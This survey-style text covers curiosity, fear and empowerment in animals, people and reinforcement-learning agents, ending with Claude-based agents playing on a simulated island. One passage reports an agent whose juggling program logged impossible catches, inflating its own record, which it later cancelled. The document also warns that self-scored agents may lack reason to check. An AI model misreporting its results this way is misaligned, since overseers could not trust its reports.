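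The extrinsic reward can teach an agent to avoid a cliff, but only after the agent has fallen off it. This is tolerable in a video game, where the agent can die and restart thousands of times, but not for an animal, which cannot restart after a fatal fall.

The agent would also have difficulty learning p from experience. Under the rule used to estimate the odds for the two levers, it would put the chance of disaster at 1/2 before its first attempt. It would need 99 harmless attempts to bring the estimate below 1%, but with an estimate of 1/2 it would never make the first. A rat reduces the risk of the first attempt by nibbling, which is less likely to kill it than eating a meal and teaches it nearly as much. The other solution is to start with a better estimate, from evolution or from somebody else's experience.

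### Mice and a new object

Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues placed a new object in a familiar arena and filmed how 26 mice responded (*Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction*, 2022). In the first ten minutes, every mouse approached with its nose towards the object and its tail behind, a posture that resembles risk assessment. Some mice later relaxed and exposed their tails to the object, but others never did.

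Mice that already knew the object but did not expect it there also kept their tails behind them at first. However, they began exposing their tails much sooner than mice new to the object, and they spent more time nearby. The initial caution therefore seems to be a response to something unexpected, while the object's novelty delays the relaxed stage.

Dopamine in the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, appears to sustain this caution. Mice with a larger dopamine response there spent less time near the object, and when Akiti and colleagues destroyed the relevant dopamine neurons, mice exposed their tails more often. In their model, a new object starts with a predicted threat that depends on how physically conspicuous it is. This predicted threat works like an exploration bonus with the sign reversed. Harmless visits gradually reduce the prediction at the object, but meanwhile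 the mouse learns to expect the threat earlier, on its way there. If that expectation crosses a threshold, the mouse stops approaching and never finds out that the object is harmless.

Hunger shifts the balance between curiosity and fear. Kamath, Lodder and colleagues (2025), in *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling*, found that hungry mice stayed longer at a new object and exposed their tails for more of that time, but did not approach significantly more often. Their dopamine response also faded faster over repeated visits. When Kamath and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons in hungry mice that were near the object, the mice stayed for less time. This result suggests that hunger reduced the perceived threat, though it might also have raised the value of whatever the mice hoped to find.

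### Planning for a predator that isn't there

Shen and Dayan (2025), in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, modelled the same 26 mice as planners that weigh possible rewards against an imagined predator. They classed 12 as brave, 9 as timid (these never exposed their tails) and 5 as intermediate. The model mouse chooses between staying in a safe "nest", approaching cautiously and approaching confidently. A confident approach gathers information faster but makes escape less likely if a predator appears. Four quantities do most of the work:

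- **Hazard.** The probability of detection rises with every step the mouse spends at the object. At step τ it is h = 1 − (1 − θ₁)(1 − θ₂)…(1 − θ_τ), where each θ is the extra danger of one step. If θ₁ is 0 and the others are 0.2, the hazard is 0.2 at the second step, 0.36 at the third and 0.49 at the fourth. The mouse starts with beliefs about each θ and revises them after every safe visit.
- **Exploration pool.** The mouse starts with a stock G₀ of intrinsic reward, which it uses up at the object.
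- **Forgetting rate.** The pool refills at a rate f while the mouse is in the nest, so even timid mice keep coming back.
- **Risk sensitivity.** The mouse judges a plan by the average of its worst outcomes, a measure called conditional value at risk. A parameter α sets what fraction of outcomes counts. At α = 1 the mouse uses the ordinary average, and at α = 0.1 it considers only the worst tenth.

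In the fitted model, brave mice start with flexible beliefs and expect little extra danger from long visits. After a few safe visits they stay longer and so learn more. Timid mice hold pessimistic beliefs more firmly and make only short visits, so the pool runs low before their beliefs have changed much. Shen and Dayan predict that even these mice would eventually relax, but the experiment was too short to show it. The model has nine parameters per mouse and fits averages over a few phases of behaviour, so a good fit is only moderate evidence that mice plan in this way.

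The model also couldn't tell whether a timid mouse dislikes risk or overestimates the danger. The price of a mistake shows why. If p is smaller than α, the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes is

$$g - \frac{p}{\alpha}V$$

A mouse with α = 0.1 that correctly estimates the danger at 0.5% therefore acts like a mouse with α = 1 that estimates it at 5%. Shen and Dayan could fit the full range of behaviour equally well by fixing α at 1 and varying only the beliefs. Varying only α did not work, because some mice accepted visits of medium length but not long ones, which requires different beliefs about different steps. Testing mice in a series of environments with some real danger might separate the two explanations, since experience corrects a mistaken belief but does not change an aversion to risk.

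### Agents that must try everything

Much of reinforcement-learning theory avoids the problem of fatal mistakes by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from any mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) dropped this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They considered *asymptotically optimal* agents, whose expected future reward eventually approaches the best available from their current situation, in any environment a computer could simulate. This standard is lenient because even an agent trapped in a pit meets it by doing as well as is possible from there.

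Even so, such an agent has to keep trying everything:

1. Suppose the agent gives up on some sequence of actions after n attempts, although it keeps getting the opportunity to try again.
2. There is another possible environment that looks identical up to that point, but in which one more attempt would bring the maximum reward forever.
3. The agent would have the same experiences there, so it would give up there too, and would permanently fall short of the best it could do.
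4. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal in every environment. An agent that is must repeat the sequence infinitely often.

Some of the sequences the agent repeats may be deadly. If a sequence has a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000. Cohen and colleagues conclude that, with probability 1, the agent will either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world would have to lose many of its options to reach it.

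The proof assumes that no course of action in the real environment has a value approaching the maximum, since an agent that found one could stop exploring. It also assumes that the agent has an unlimited lifetime and rules out no computable environment in advance. Under these assumptions, no agent can be guaranteed to eventually find the best policy in every environment without taking every recurring risk. Agents with a count bonus generally have no such guarantee, so the theorem doesn't show whether they are safe.

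An agent can avoid this danger by giving up that guarantee. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1/2, and another gives either 0 forever or 1 from some unknown time onwards. An agent that initially considers the two possibilities equally likely should try the uncertain action once at the start, which raises its expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the action still gives nothing at step 100, the agent should be about 99% sure that it never will, and further attempts aren't worth the lost reward, although the agent may be wrong. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he could never safely find out.

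### Adding caution

*Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2026) divides safe methods into those that change what the agent optimises and those that change how it explores. Methods of the first kind differ from one another in how they evaluate the same gamble. In the table below, exploring gains 1 and has a 0.5% chance of losing 100.

| Rule | Value of exploring | When the agent explores |
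|---|---|---|
| Novelty bonus alone | 1 | Whatever the danger |
| Expected value | 0.5 | If p is below 1% |
| Average of the worst 10% of outcomes | −4 | If p is below 0.1% |
| Worst case | −99 | Only if there is no danger |
| Expected value, with total danger limited to 1% | 0.5 | Twice, then no more |

The last rule is a constrained method, which keeps harm separate from reward so that a large reward can't outweigh the danger. It needs an explicit measure of harm and a limit on it. All the rules that consider danger also need some estimate of p, which an agent in a new place lacks.

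Methods that change how the agent explores can work without a precise estimate. Gehring and Precup's method, which Mahajan and Seymour describe, keeps a running average of the size of the agent's errors in predicting future reward, and makes actions with large errors less attractive. This is close to a prediction-error bonus with a minus sign. It keeps the agent in predictable places, which are often safer, but also steers it away from discoveries, because an unexpected reward produces a large error too.

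Mahajan and colleagues proposed a fear system whose influence rises and falls with uncertainty. It encourages withdrawal while outcomes are hard to predict, and a reward-seeking system regains control as the agent learns. Wang and colleagues used separate controllers for reward and punishment in a wheeled robot, and learning to avoid "pain" early helped the robot reach goals later. But caution usually involves a trade-off. Mahajan and Seymour cite theoretical results in which stricter safety constraints slow the learning of rewards.

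Cohen and colleagues' solution is an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. When it expects to learn a lot from exploring, it is more likely to let a mentor, such as a human, choose the next action. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of asking for help falls to zero. In a simple environment with traps and a weak mentor, it also did better than the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents. The mentor must be trustworthy but need not recognise every danger. Cohen and colleagues expect that in complex environments a mentor will avoid some deadly sequences of actions because they are too complicated and unfamiliar for it to try.

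## Empowerment and the preference for control

The exploration bonuses described so far reward an agent for finding things out. *Empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes, even if there is nothing left to find out. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) use a corkscrew as an example. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, and without working out how it would affect their survival. Natural selection gives too little feedback to shape a response to every situation, so evolution may have given organisms a general preference for being prepared.

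Empowerment also treats danger differently than a novelty bonus does. An animal killed by a fall can't influence anything, so its empowerment is zero. An agent seeking empowerment that could predict the fall would therefore avoid it without a separate measure of harm, although it would still need some source for that prediction.

### Counting the outcomes an agent can choose

The definition uses *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let A be a sequence of actions and S′ the state the agent observes afterwards. Empowerment is the largest mutual information between the two that any way of choosing the actions could produce:

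$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S') = \max_{p(a)} \big[H(S') - H(S'\mid A)\big]$$

The first term is high if the agent could end up in many different states. The second subtracts the part of that variety that comes from chance. If every action has only one possible result, the second term is zero and empowerment is log₂ of the number of states the agent can reach and tell apart.

Klyubin and colleagues' first example was a grid on which the agent can move north, south, east or west, or stay where it is. In the open, these five actions lead to five different squares, so the agent's empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and have the same result as staying, which leaves three squares and an empowerment of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Because the formula takes the maximum over action probabilities, the corner value is for an agent that makes the three results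 equally likely. If the agent chose all five actions equally often, it would stay in the corner 60% of the time, and the mutual information would be only 1.37 bits.

The table below adds longer plans and three televisions. For the televisions, the agent observes only the screen.

| Situation | What the agent can determine | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Open grid, one move | Which of 5 squares | 2.32 |
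| Corner, one move | Which of 3 squares | 1.58 |
| Open grid, five moves | Which of 61 squares | 5.93 |
| Corner, five moves | Which of 21 squares | 4.39 |
| Television that changes channel at random | Nothing | 0 |
| Button that jumps to a different random channel | Whether the picture changes | 1 |
| Remote control that selects any of eight channels | Which of 8 pictures | 3 |

The first television adds nothing to empowerment, however surprising its pictures are. The random button, which trapped several of the curious agents, is worth 1 bit because the agent controls whether the channel changes but not which channel comes next. Adding more random channels would increase surprise but not empowerment.

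A working remote control is more of a trap. Suppose it lies on one square of the open grid, and the agent observes both its own position and the screen. From that square, one action can lead to any of four other squares or eight channels. That makes 12 possible results, or 3.58 bits of empowerment, compared with 2.32 bits elsewhere. An agent that maximised empowerment one step ahead would settle there even if it had seen every channel a thousand times. It wouldn't need to press any buttons, since empowerment depends only on what it could do.

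The ten rooms show that empowerment can also miss what the designer wants. From any room, an agent that knows all the doors can reach n + 1 different places with a plan of n moves, for any n up to ten, so all ten rooms are equally attractive. If there is nothing to do in the vault, the vault's empowerment is zero and the agent should stay out. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that an empowerment-driven agent won't seek a goal that offers few options. They describe empowerment as a complement to curiosity, because it picks out good places once the agent knows how its surroundings work but doesn't reward the agent for learning how they work.

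### Estimating empowerment in larger worlds

Counting results soon becomes impractical. With five actions, there are 3,125 plans of five moves and nearly ten million of ten. If chance affects the results, the program also has to search for the best probabilities for choosing each plan. The standard method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, starts with equal probabilities and repeatedly raises those of plans whose results stand out from the rest. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes this as too much computation for a robot to do while moving, because each step requires extensive sampling.

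Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the exact calculation with a guessing game. One part of the program proposes a plan, and another, q, looks at the states before and after and estimates which plan the agent carried out. The better these estimates are, the more the plans must have affected the result:

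$$I(A;S') \;\ge\; H(A) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(A\mid s,S')\big]$$

On the open grid, a perfect guesser gives the correct 2.32 bits. If the guesser can't tell east from west and gives each a probability of one half, it loses 1 bit on two of the five actions, so the estimate falls to 1.92 bits. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes training that alternates between improving the guesses and improving the choice of plans. Because the estimate never exceeds the true value, an agent with a poor guesser may overlook places where it has a lot of control.

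*Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (2019) points out that a reliable lower bound on mutual information can require exponentially many samples if nothing is known about the distribution. To make empowerment easier to estimate, it learns a compact representation of camera images.

Another approach, which *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) applies to groups of agents, treats the effect of small changes in action as linear and adds normally distributed noise to the sensor. The agent's influence then splits into independent directions, each of which contributes

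$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\Big(1+\frac{\text{signal power}}{\text{noise power}}\Big)$$

bits. A direction in which the agent's effect has 15 times the power of the noise contributes 2 bits, and one with three times the power contributes 1. The program divides a limited amount of action power among the directions to make the total as large as possible.

Most of this work assumes that the agent fixes its whole plan in advance. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), which measures the empowerment of a person who acts alongside a robot, instead lets each action depend on everything observed so far. This is more realistic for people, who can change their minds halfway through a plan.

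### Choosing to have a choice

Salge and colleagues hypothesise that organisms without a specific goal behave as if they were maximising empowerment. They don't claim that animals calculate empowerment, and they say the evidence is not yet conclusive. Experiments that let an animal choose whether to have a choice could provide more evidence.

In 1980, Catania and Sagvolden gave pigeons a task with two stages. Pecking one key in the first stage led to a second stage with several keys that could produce food, and pecking the other led to one with only one such key. The food came on the same schedule in both cases, but the pigeons preferred the stage with several keys. Suzuki reported a similar preference in long-tailed macaques in 1999.

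People also prefer to have control. In an experiment by Leotti and Delgado (2011), one cue signaled that participants would choose between two keys, and another that they would have to press the key the computer chose. Both kinds of trial paid the same on average, but participants liked the choice cue better. It also produced more activity in the striatum, which responded to wins on a slot machine as well. Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) let people delegate decisions that could win or lose them money. People kept control more often than was best for their earnings, even after the experimenters accounted for how well participants expected to do, so overconfidence didn't explain the result.

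Strictly speaking, the pigeons and Leotti and Delgado's participants weren't choosing empowerment. Any working key brought the pigeons the same food, and the participants' choice of key didn't improve their pay, so the choice gave them about 0 bits of empowerment over food or money. They may have behaved as though it gave them more. An agent can only estimate its empowerment from its own model of the world, and a person who thinks the choice of key matters will overestimate it. The gamblers who were encouraged by near misses only when they had picked the picture themselves may have made the same mistake.

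Mistry and Liljeholm (2016) came closer to testing empowerment itself. They varied *instrumental divergence*, which is how much the available actions differ in the outcomes they tend to produce. In the earlier example, lever A always lights the lamp and lever B lights it half the time, so their divergence is 0.31 bits. If B never lit the lamp, the divergence would be 1 bit. Empowerment for the original pair is slightly higher, at 0.32 bits, because divergence assumes that the agent chooses both actions equally often, whereas empowerment is the maximum over all choice frequencies, reached here when the agent pulls B 40% of the time.

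In the first experiment, people preferred the option with high divergence even when it offered no more money and its outcomes were no less predictable overall. A second experiment compared choosing for oneself with automatic play to test whether people simply wanted a variety of outcomes, and the preference for control remained.

A rival explanation is that people and animals learn differently from choices they make themselves. Suppose a learner moves its estimate of an option 20% of the way towards each success but only 10% towards each failure. For an option that pays half the time, the estimate settles around 0.67 instead of 0.5. If this bias applies only to free choices, as some experiments on people suggest, then a stage with a choice will come to seem more rewarding than an identical stage without one. This could explain the pigeon results and perhaps the cue results in the brain-imaging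 study. It fits Mistry and Liljeholm's first experiment less well, because people could choose freely under both high and low divergence.

The preference could also be a form of insurance. If each key has a 10% chance of breaking, independently of the others, a pigeon with one key has a 10% chance of going hungry, compared with 1% for a pigeon with two. High divergence similarly protects against a change of taste, because someone who can produce either outcome can switch when the other becomes more valuable. This explanation is compatible with Salge and colleagues' account, which treats empowerment as a proxy for preparedness. But it implies that the preference would have evolved because control was useful, even if the animal now wants control for its own sake. These experiments don't show whether the animal wants control for its own sake or for the protection it provides.

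### Nearly 30,000 alchemists

The largest study of empowerment in people used *Little Alchemy 2*, an online game in which players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine elements two at a time to make new ones. Fire and earth, for example, make lava. The game has 720 elements, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations (about 1.3%) produce anything. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed data from 29,493 people who started playing in June 2019. On average they tried 158 combinations and ended with 51 elements, though nine people found all 720.

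Brändle and colleagues defined an element's empowerment as the number of different elements it can help to create. Combining life with clay makes a human, which leads to 83 other elements, so it is much more empowering than combining life with space, which makes an alien and leads to only one. This definition simplifies the original measure by counting results without taking a logarithm. It also doesn't need to account for chance, since the same pair always makes the same thing. The game never takes an element away, so players can't lose options as someone could by walking into a corner.

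The rival motive was uncertainty, which favours elements that the player has rarely used. Its formula, √(log T / (n + 1)) for an element used n times in T attempts, is a variant of the count bonus. Programs that followed each motive played the game 1,000 times for 200 turns. The uncertainty program did only slightly better than chance and worse than people. The empowerment program did better than people, but it had access to the game's true recipes.

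To approximate what people might guess, Brändle and colleagues trained two neural networks on word meanings and part of the recipe list. One estimated whether a combination would work and the other what it would make. The empowerment of combining A and B is then

$$E(A,B) = P(\text{works})\sum_i P(\text{result is } i)\,E(i)$$

If a pair has a 50% chance of working, and would then make a human with probability 0.8 or an alien with probability 0.2, its value is 0.5 × (0.8 × 83 + 0.2 × 1), or 33.3. The study used only predictions for combinations absent from the networks' training data.

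Brändle and colleagues then compared each combination a player tried with a random one that the player could have tried. Empowerment predicted the choice better than uncertainty, with regression weights of 0.38 and 0.22. Players were also more likely to continue after making empowering elements. Success in itself made them slightly more likely to stop, perhaps because they liked to end on a success.

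The main difficulty is that players may simply have preferred combinations that seemed likely to work, since a combination must work to be empowering. When Brändle and colleagues compared successful choices only with successful alternatives, and failures only with failures, empowerment based on the true recipes still had a significant effect, but its weight was just 0.08. Another analysis, which controlled for the predicted chance of success, gave a weight of 0.12. These weights come from different versions of the model, so they aren't directly comparable with 0.38, but they suggest that much of the original effect came from expected success. Players also strongly favoured elements they had just used. The game encouraged this by leaving failed elements in the play area, though a smaller preference remained in a version without a play area.

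A controlled experiment tested whether players needed to understand the elements. In *Tiny Alchemy*, 97 people played a similar game with ordinary names and pictures. In *Tiny Pixels*, 98 others played with the same hidden recipes but saw scrambled pictures and made-up names such as "Vode" and "Phrime".

| | *Tiny Alchemy* | *Tiny Pixels* |
|---|---|---|
| Average combinations tried | 466 | 159 |
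| Average elements at the end | 89 | 28 |
| Weight on empowerment | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Weight on uncertainty | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Brändle and colleagues conclude that removing the meanings eliminated the drive for empowerment. The result is equally consistent with players still wanting empowering elements but being unable to pursue them without knowing that a Vode leads to more things than a Phrime. It does show that people used their knowledge of the world to look ahead in the ordinary game.

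Both groups in this experiment earned 10 cents per new element, so empowering elements helped them earn more money. Players of the original game earned nothing, but many presumably wanted to collect as many elements as they could, and "human" is more useful for that than "alien". A stricter test would be to tell players that their next combination is their last. Players who only wanted a bigger collection would then have no reason to prefer making a human, but those who valued the options themselves might still prefer it.

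### Language models at the same game

*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) tested five language models on the game *Little Alchemy 2*. Each model had 500 attempts and was given the rules, its current elements and a history of what it had tried.

| Player | Average elements found |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
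| People, within 500 attempts | 42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85 |
| o1 | 177 |

The two models that did better than people, DeepSeek-R1 and o1, had been trained to reason at length before answering. But the comparison favours the models, because 90% of the people stopped before 500 attempts. The paid players of *Tiny Alchemy* made 466 attempts on average and ended with 89 elements, about as many as DeepSeek-R1, although their game was smaller. Recipe lists for *Little Alchemy 2* are also easy to find online, so some models may have memorised combinations from their training data.

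Most of the models gave almost no weight to empowerment and relied on uncertainty, while o1 gave empowerment more weight than people did. Pan and colleagues raised an element's empowerment score each time it was part of a successful new combination and lowered it slightly after a failure. A model that returned to elements that had worked before would therefore seem to seek empowerment, and o1 had the most successes to return to. Making the other models' choices more random increased their weight on uncertainty and moderately improved their results, but didn't affect their weight on empowerment.

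The paper's title comes from an analysis of Llama 3.1 70B, which processes its input through 80 layers in sequence. Pan and colleagues looked for units whose activity tracked uncertainty or empowerment. The strongest correlations were 0.73 for uncertainty, at layer 2, and 0.55 for empowerment, at layer 72. The units that best predicted the model's choice were in layer 1. They infer that the model chooses before processing empowerment. But activity in layer 1 could predict the choice without determining it, for example if it reflected how often an element appeared in the history. Switching off the empowerment unit also reduced choices guided by empowerment, which is hard to explain if the model had already chosen at layer 1.

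These five models are now well behind the best available. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) includes another discovery game, *PrimordialSoup*, in which players work out the recipes for reactions and plan a synthesis on a limited budget. On the benchmark's normalised scale, the best human player scored 100 in the first of five rounds. GPT-6 Astra also reached 100 in every trial, but took three rounds on average. GPT-5.6 Sol's best rounds averaged 89. Claude Opus 5 averaged 82 with one set of supporting software and 72 with another, so part of the difference between models may come from that software. The benchmark compares the models with one exceptional player instead of a typical one. Its scores measure how well the models learned the recipes, not whether they looked for elements that would open up more options.

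## Play and agents that set their own goals

Most people who spent hours on *Little Alchemy 2* would probably say they were playing. An animal can't say so, which makes its play as hard to identify as its curiosity. The psychologist Gordon Burghardt proposed five criteria in 2005 that could apply to any species. A behaviour counts as play only if it meets all of them:

1. It doesn't fully serve a purpose in the form or setting in which it occurs.
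2. It is spontaneous, voluntary or rewarding in itself.
3. It differs from the serious version of the behaviour, for example because it is exaggerated, incomplete or premature.
4. The animal repeats it, but not in a rigid form.
5. The animal is fed, healthy and free from stress when it starts.

The fourth criterion for play excludes the pacing of a caged animal, and learning isn't part of any of the five. In the 1960s, the psychologist Corinne Hutt distinguished exploration, in which a child finds out what an object does, from play, in which the child tries out what she can do with it. Bonuses for novelty, surprise and information gain mostly correspond to exploration in this sense.

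### Bees with balls and rats that hide

Galpayage Dona and colleagues applied the criteria to bumblebees in 2022. Forty-five bees could walk straight to a feeding area or leave the path to reach small wooden balls. Individual bees rolled balls between 1 and 117 times, although this brought them no food. In a second experiment, 42 other bees learned that a chamber of one colour contained balls and a chamber of another colour did not. When both chambers were later empty, the bees preferred the colour of the one that had contained balls.

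The second experiment is the better evidence for the second criterion, because it suggests that the bees found rolling rewarding in itself. The bees also had plenty of food, and their movements differed from those they use in foraging and mating. The first criterion is harder to establish. Rolling a ball might be practice for handling flowers or a misdirected attempt to clear the nest, or it might have a purpose that observers don't recognise.

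In 2019, Reinhold and colleagues taught six adolescent rats to play hide-and-seek with an experimenter in a room full of boxes. All six learned to seek, and five also learned to hide. When hiding, they preferred opaque boxes to transparent ones and stayed quieter than when seeking. The experimenter rewarded them with tickling and rough play, never food, so they might have hidden only to get tickled and not for the game itself. However, rats that had been found often ran off and hid again, which delayed the tickling. This suggests they also liked the game, though they may have learned that hiding leads to more interaction.

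### The case against practice

A common explanation of play is that it trains skills the animal will need later. Lynda Sharpe tested this with wild meerkats, which play-fight constantly as pups and fight for dominance as adults. She reported in 2005 that pups that play-fought more were no more likely to win the later fights. Tim Caro had earlier found that kittens with toys did not become better hunters than kittens without them.

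Stone juggling by captive otters is also hard to classify as play. Allison and colleagues found in 2020 that frequent jugglers were no faster at getting food out of puzzles, and that otters juggled more when they were hungry. Burghardt's fifth criterion requires a playing animal to be adequately fed, so juggling while hungry might not count as play.

Other evidence is more favourable to the practice hypothesis. Robert and Johanna Fagen found that brown bear cubs that played more were more likely to survive, although healthier cubs might both play more and live longer. Play could also train something these studies did not measure, such as recovering from a fall. But such a general function is hard to test, and play that improves a skill in one species may not improve it in another. The practice hypothesis is plausible for some kinds of play, but it has failed for some of the kinds it seemed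 most likely to explain.

### Why children make things harder for themselves

Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz showed that four- and five-year-olds go to needless effort when they play. The children acted efficiently when they had to fetch or find something, but less efficiently when the same kind of task was a game. When they saw other people act inefficiently, they also inferred that those people were playing.

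Simple information gain doesn't predict this behavior. Suppose a toy is in one of eight boxes. A question that rules out half of them gives 1 bit of information, while opening one box gives 0.54 bits on average. If both take the same effort, an agent that wants to know where the toy is should ask the question. It should also walk straight to a sticker it can see, because following a winding line on the floor takes more steps and reveals nothing more about the sticker.

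The child might learn something else, such as whether she can follow the line without stepping off. An information-gain bonus could reward learning this, but only if the agent already treated "reach the sticker without leaving the line" as something to find out about. There are endless such challenges, and most are worthless. Chu and Schulz suggest that setting arbitrary goals may still help learning in the long run, because each goal gives the child a new problem to think about.

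### Agents that choose what to practise

Some reinforcement-learning agents also set themselves problems. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, call an agent *autotelic*, from the Greek for "self" and "goal", if it generates its own goals and its own learning signals. An agent that practises goals from its designer is not autotelic by this definition. In a typical design, the agent repeats five steps:

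1. It represents a possible goal as a description, such as "the red block is on the blue block", together with a test of whether the goal has been reached.
2. It chooses one goal, often the one on which it is making the fastest learning progress.
3. It acts, using a policy that takes the goal as an input alongside the current state.
4. It applies the test to the result and gives itself a reward.
5. It updates its policy and its record of progress, then chooses again.

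An agent can still learn about one goal from an attempt that fails at another. If the agent drops a block on the floor, the learning rule can count the attempt as a success at putting a block on the floor.

Progress here usually means the change in the agent's success rate, in either direction. One simple rule chooses goal *g* out of *N* with probability

$$P(g) = \frac{\varepsilon}{N} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{LP_g}{\sum_k LP_k}$$

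where LP is the size of that change and ε is the share of choices made at random. The table below gives the probabilities for three goals with ε = 0.2. In the second case, the agent has also become worse at touching a block.

| Goal | Success rate, first case | Chosen | Success rate, second case | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch a block | 95% → 95% | 7% | 95% → 75% | 39% |
| Stack two blocks | 20% → 50% | 87% | 20% → 50% | 55% |
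| Balance a block on a ball | 0% → 0% | 7% | 0% → 0% | 7% |

The agent rarely practices skills it has mastered or can't yet perform, but it returns to a skill it is losing. Choosing some goals at random matters because the third goal might become possible once the agent gets better at stacking.

This record-keeping becomes impractical when there are many goals. An agent that needed 20 attempts to measure its progress on each of 10,000 goals would make 200,000 attempts before its record was complete, and by then the early entries would be out of date. *MAGELLAN* (2025) addresses this problem in an agent built on a language model, whose goals are sentences. The model learns which goals are related, so progress on one goal changes the estimate for similar goals that the agent has not tried. The agent used these estimates to choose which goals to practise and mastered every goal in a large set,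 without an expert sorting the goals into categories. *MAGELLAN* doesn't explain where new kinds of goal would come from.

### Thirteen agents on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave their agents neither a set of goals nor a rule for choosing goals. They connected Claude Code, a coding assistant running the language model Claude Opus 4.7, to a body on a simulated island. The agent, nicknamed Eko, received text descriptions of its surroundings and could move, stop, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. The island held twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and several platforms, the tallest called the Spire. Throwing the rock hard enough produced extra cubes, an effect the agents had to discover for themselves.

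Thirteen copies of the agent each spent 30 hours alone on the virtual island. Every hour, the software reset the island and cleared the conversation, so an agent kept only what it had saved in its files. One file recorded events and another recorded techniques and beliefs. The agents had no task, score or intrinsic reward. In *Researchers Stranded an AI Agent on a Virtual Island* (Wright, 2026), Cloos said the team wanted as few constraints as possible, to see what the agents did when left to themselves.

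The agents developed different habits from the same start. Eight climbed the Spire, the first within two hours and the last in the final hour. Four built towers at least ten blocks high. Agent 12 never stepped onto a platform and spent most of its time arranging cubes into figures such as a butterfly, an anchor and a sailboat. Another agent put eight blocks around a monument and hopped from one to the next, following a rule that it must not touch the ground.

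Cloos and colleagues identify four signatures of play in this behaviour: rules the agent invents, activities it repeats with variations, make-believe, and goals it is not strongly committed to. One of their examples illustrates the risk of letting an agent score itself. Agent 10 wrote a program to juggle two blocks, recorded ten successful cycles and built a monument to mark them. It then ran 50 cycles in 2.4 seconds, although a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to rise and fall. The program had been catching most of the blocks just after releasing them. The agent cancelled its record and tried again under stricter conditions. An agent rewarded for each reported catch would have had less reason to check.

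### What the agents gained

Cloos and colleagues then gave the 13 experienced agents four tasks, with an hour for each, and compared them with 13 new agents with blank memory files.

| Task | Experienced agents | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Built more than two five-block towers | 8 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Average number of objects placed on the Spire | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Failed to throw a block onto the Spire from the ground | 3 of 13 | More than half |
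| Tallest tower | About the same | About the same |

The model's weights never changed, so the files must account for the difference. Cloos and colleagues confirmed this by deleting every mention of making cubes with the rock from one agent's files. That agent's average fell from six towers to two, while its other scores stayed the same. Six agents also surprised the researchers with another useful technique, throwing a block in mid-jump so that it keeps the speed of the jump and flies much higher. A coding model had added this feature while writing the simulator, without the team asking for it.

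The files could also do harm. Two experienced agents built towers only four blocks high, while every newcomer built at least one taller tower. One of the agents had written in its notes that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that throwing worked better. Its towers became taller once the researchers removed this belief. Agent 12 had recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing and told itself not to waste time on it. It therefore never collected the evidence that would have corrected the mistake, like the timid mice that stopped approaching a harmless object. The researchers edited the files of only three agents, which they selected themselves, and ran each version five times on each task.

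The newcomers had no experience of any kind, so these results show that 30 hours on the island helped, but not that play did. To isolate play, Cloos and colleagues would need a third group that spent 30 hours on the island working through a list of tests. They could also check, as Sharpe did with the meerkats, whether the agents that played most did best. Agent 12's 29 hours of drawings suggest that the relationship may be weak, at least for climbing. In an interview with Czech television, reported in ČT24's *AI krabi prozkoumávali svůj virtuální svět. Chovali se jako zvídavé děti*, Cloos says that the agents' play shares some causal mechanisms with that of people and animals. This goes further than the paper, in which he and his colleagues write that they do not identify the mechanisms behind the behaviour.

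### Whether it was play

The behaviour clearly meets Burghardt's fourth criterion, since the agents returned to activities and varied them. The other criteria are harder to apply. An agent with no task has no serious behaviour to compare its games with, and one that can't be hungry or ill meets the fifth criterion automatically. Burghardt agrees that the work meets some of his criteria, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026).

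The second criterion, spontaneity, is the most doubtful. In the main runs, a file described Eko as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. Whenever an agent ended its turn, it received an automatic request not to stop and to do whatever it wanted. In trials without the hourly reset, agents often started idling after a few hours.

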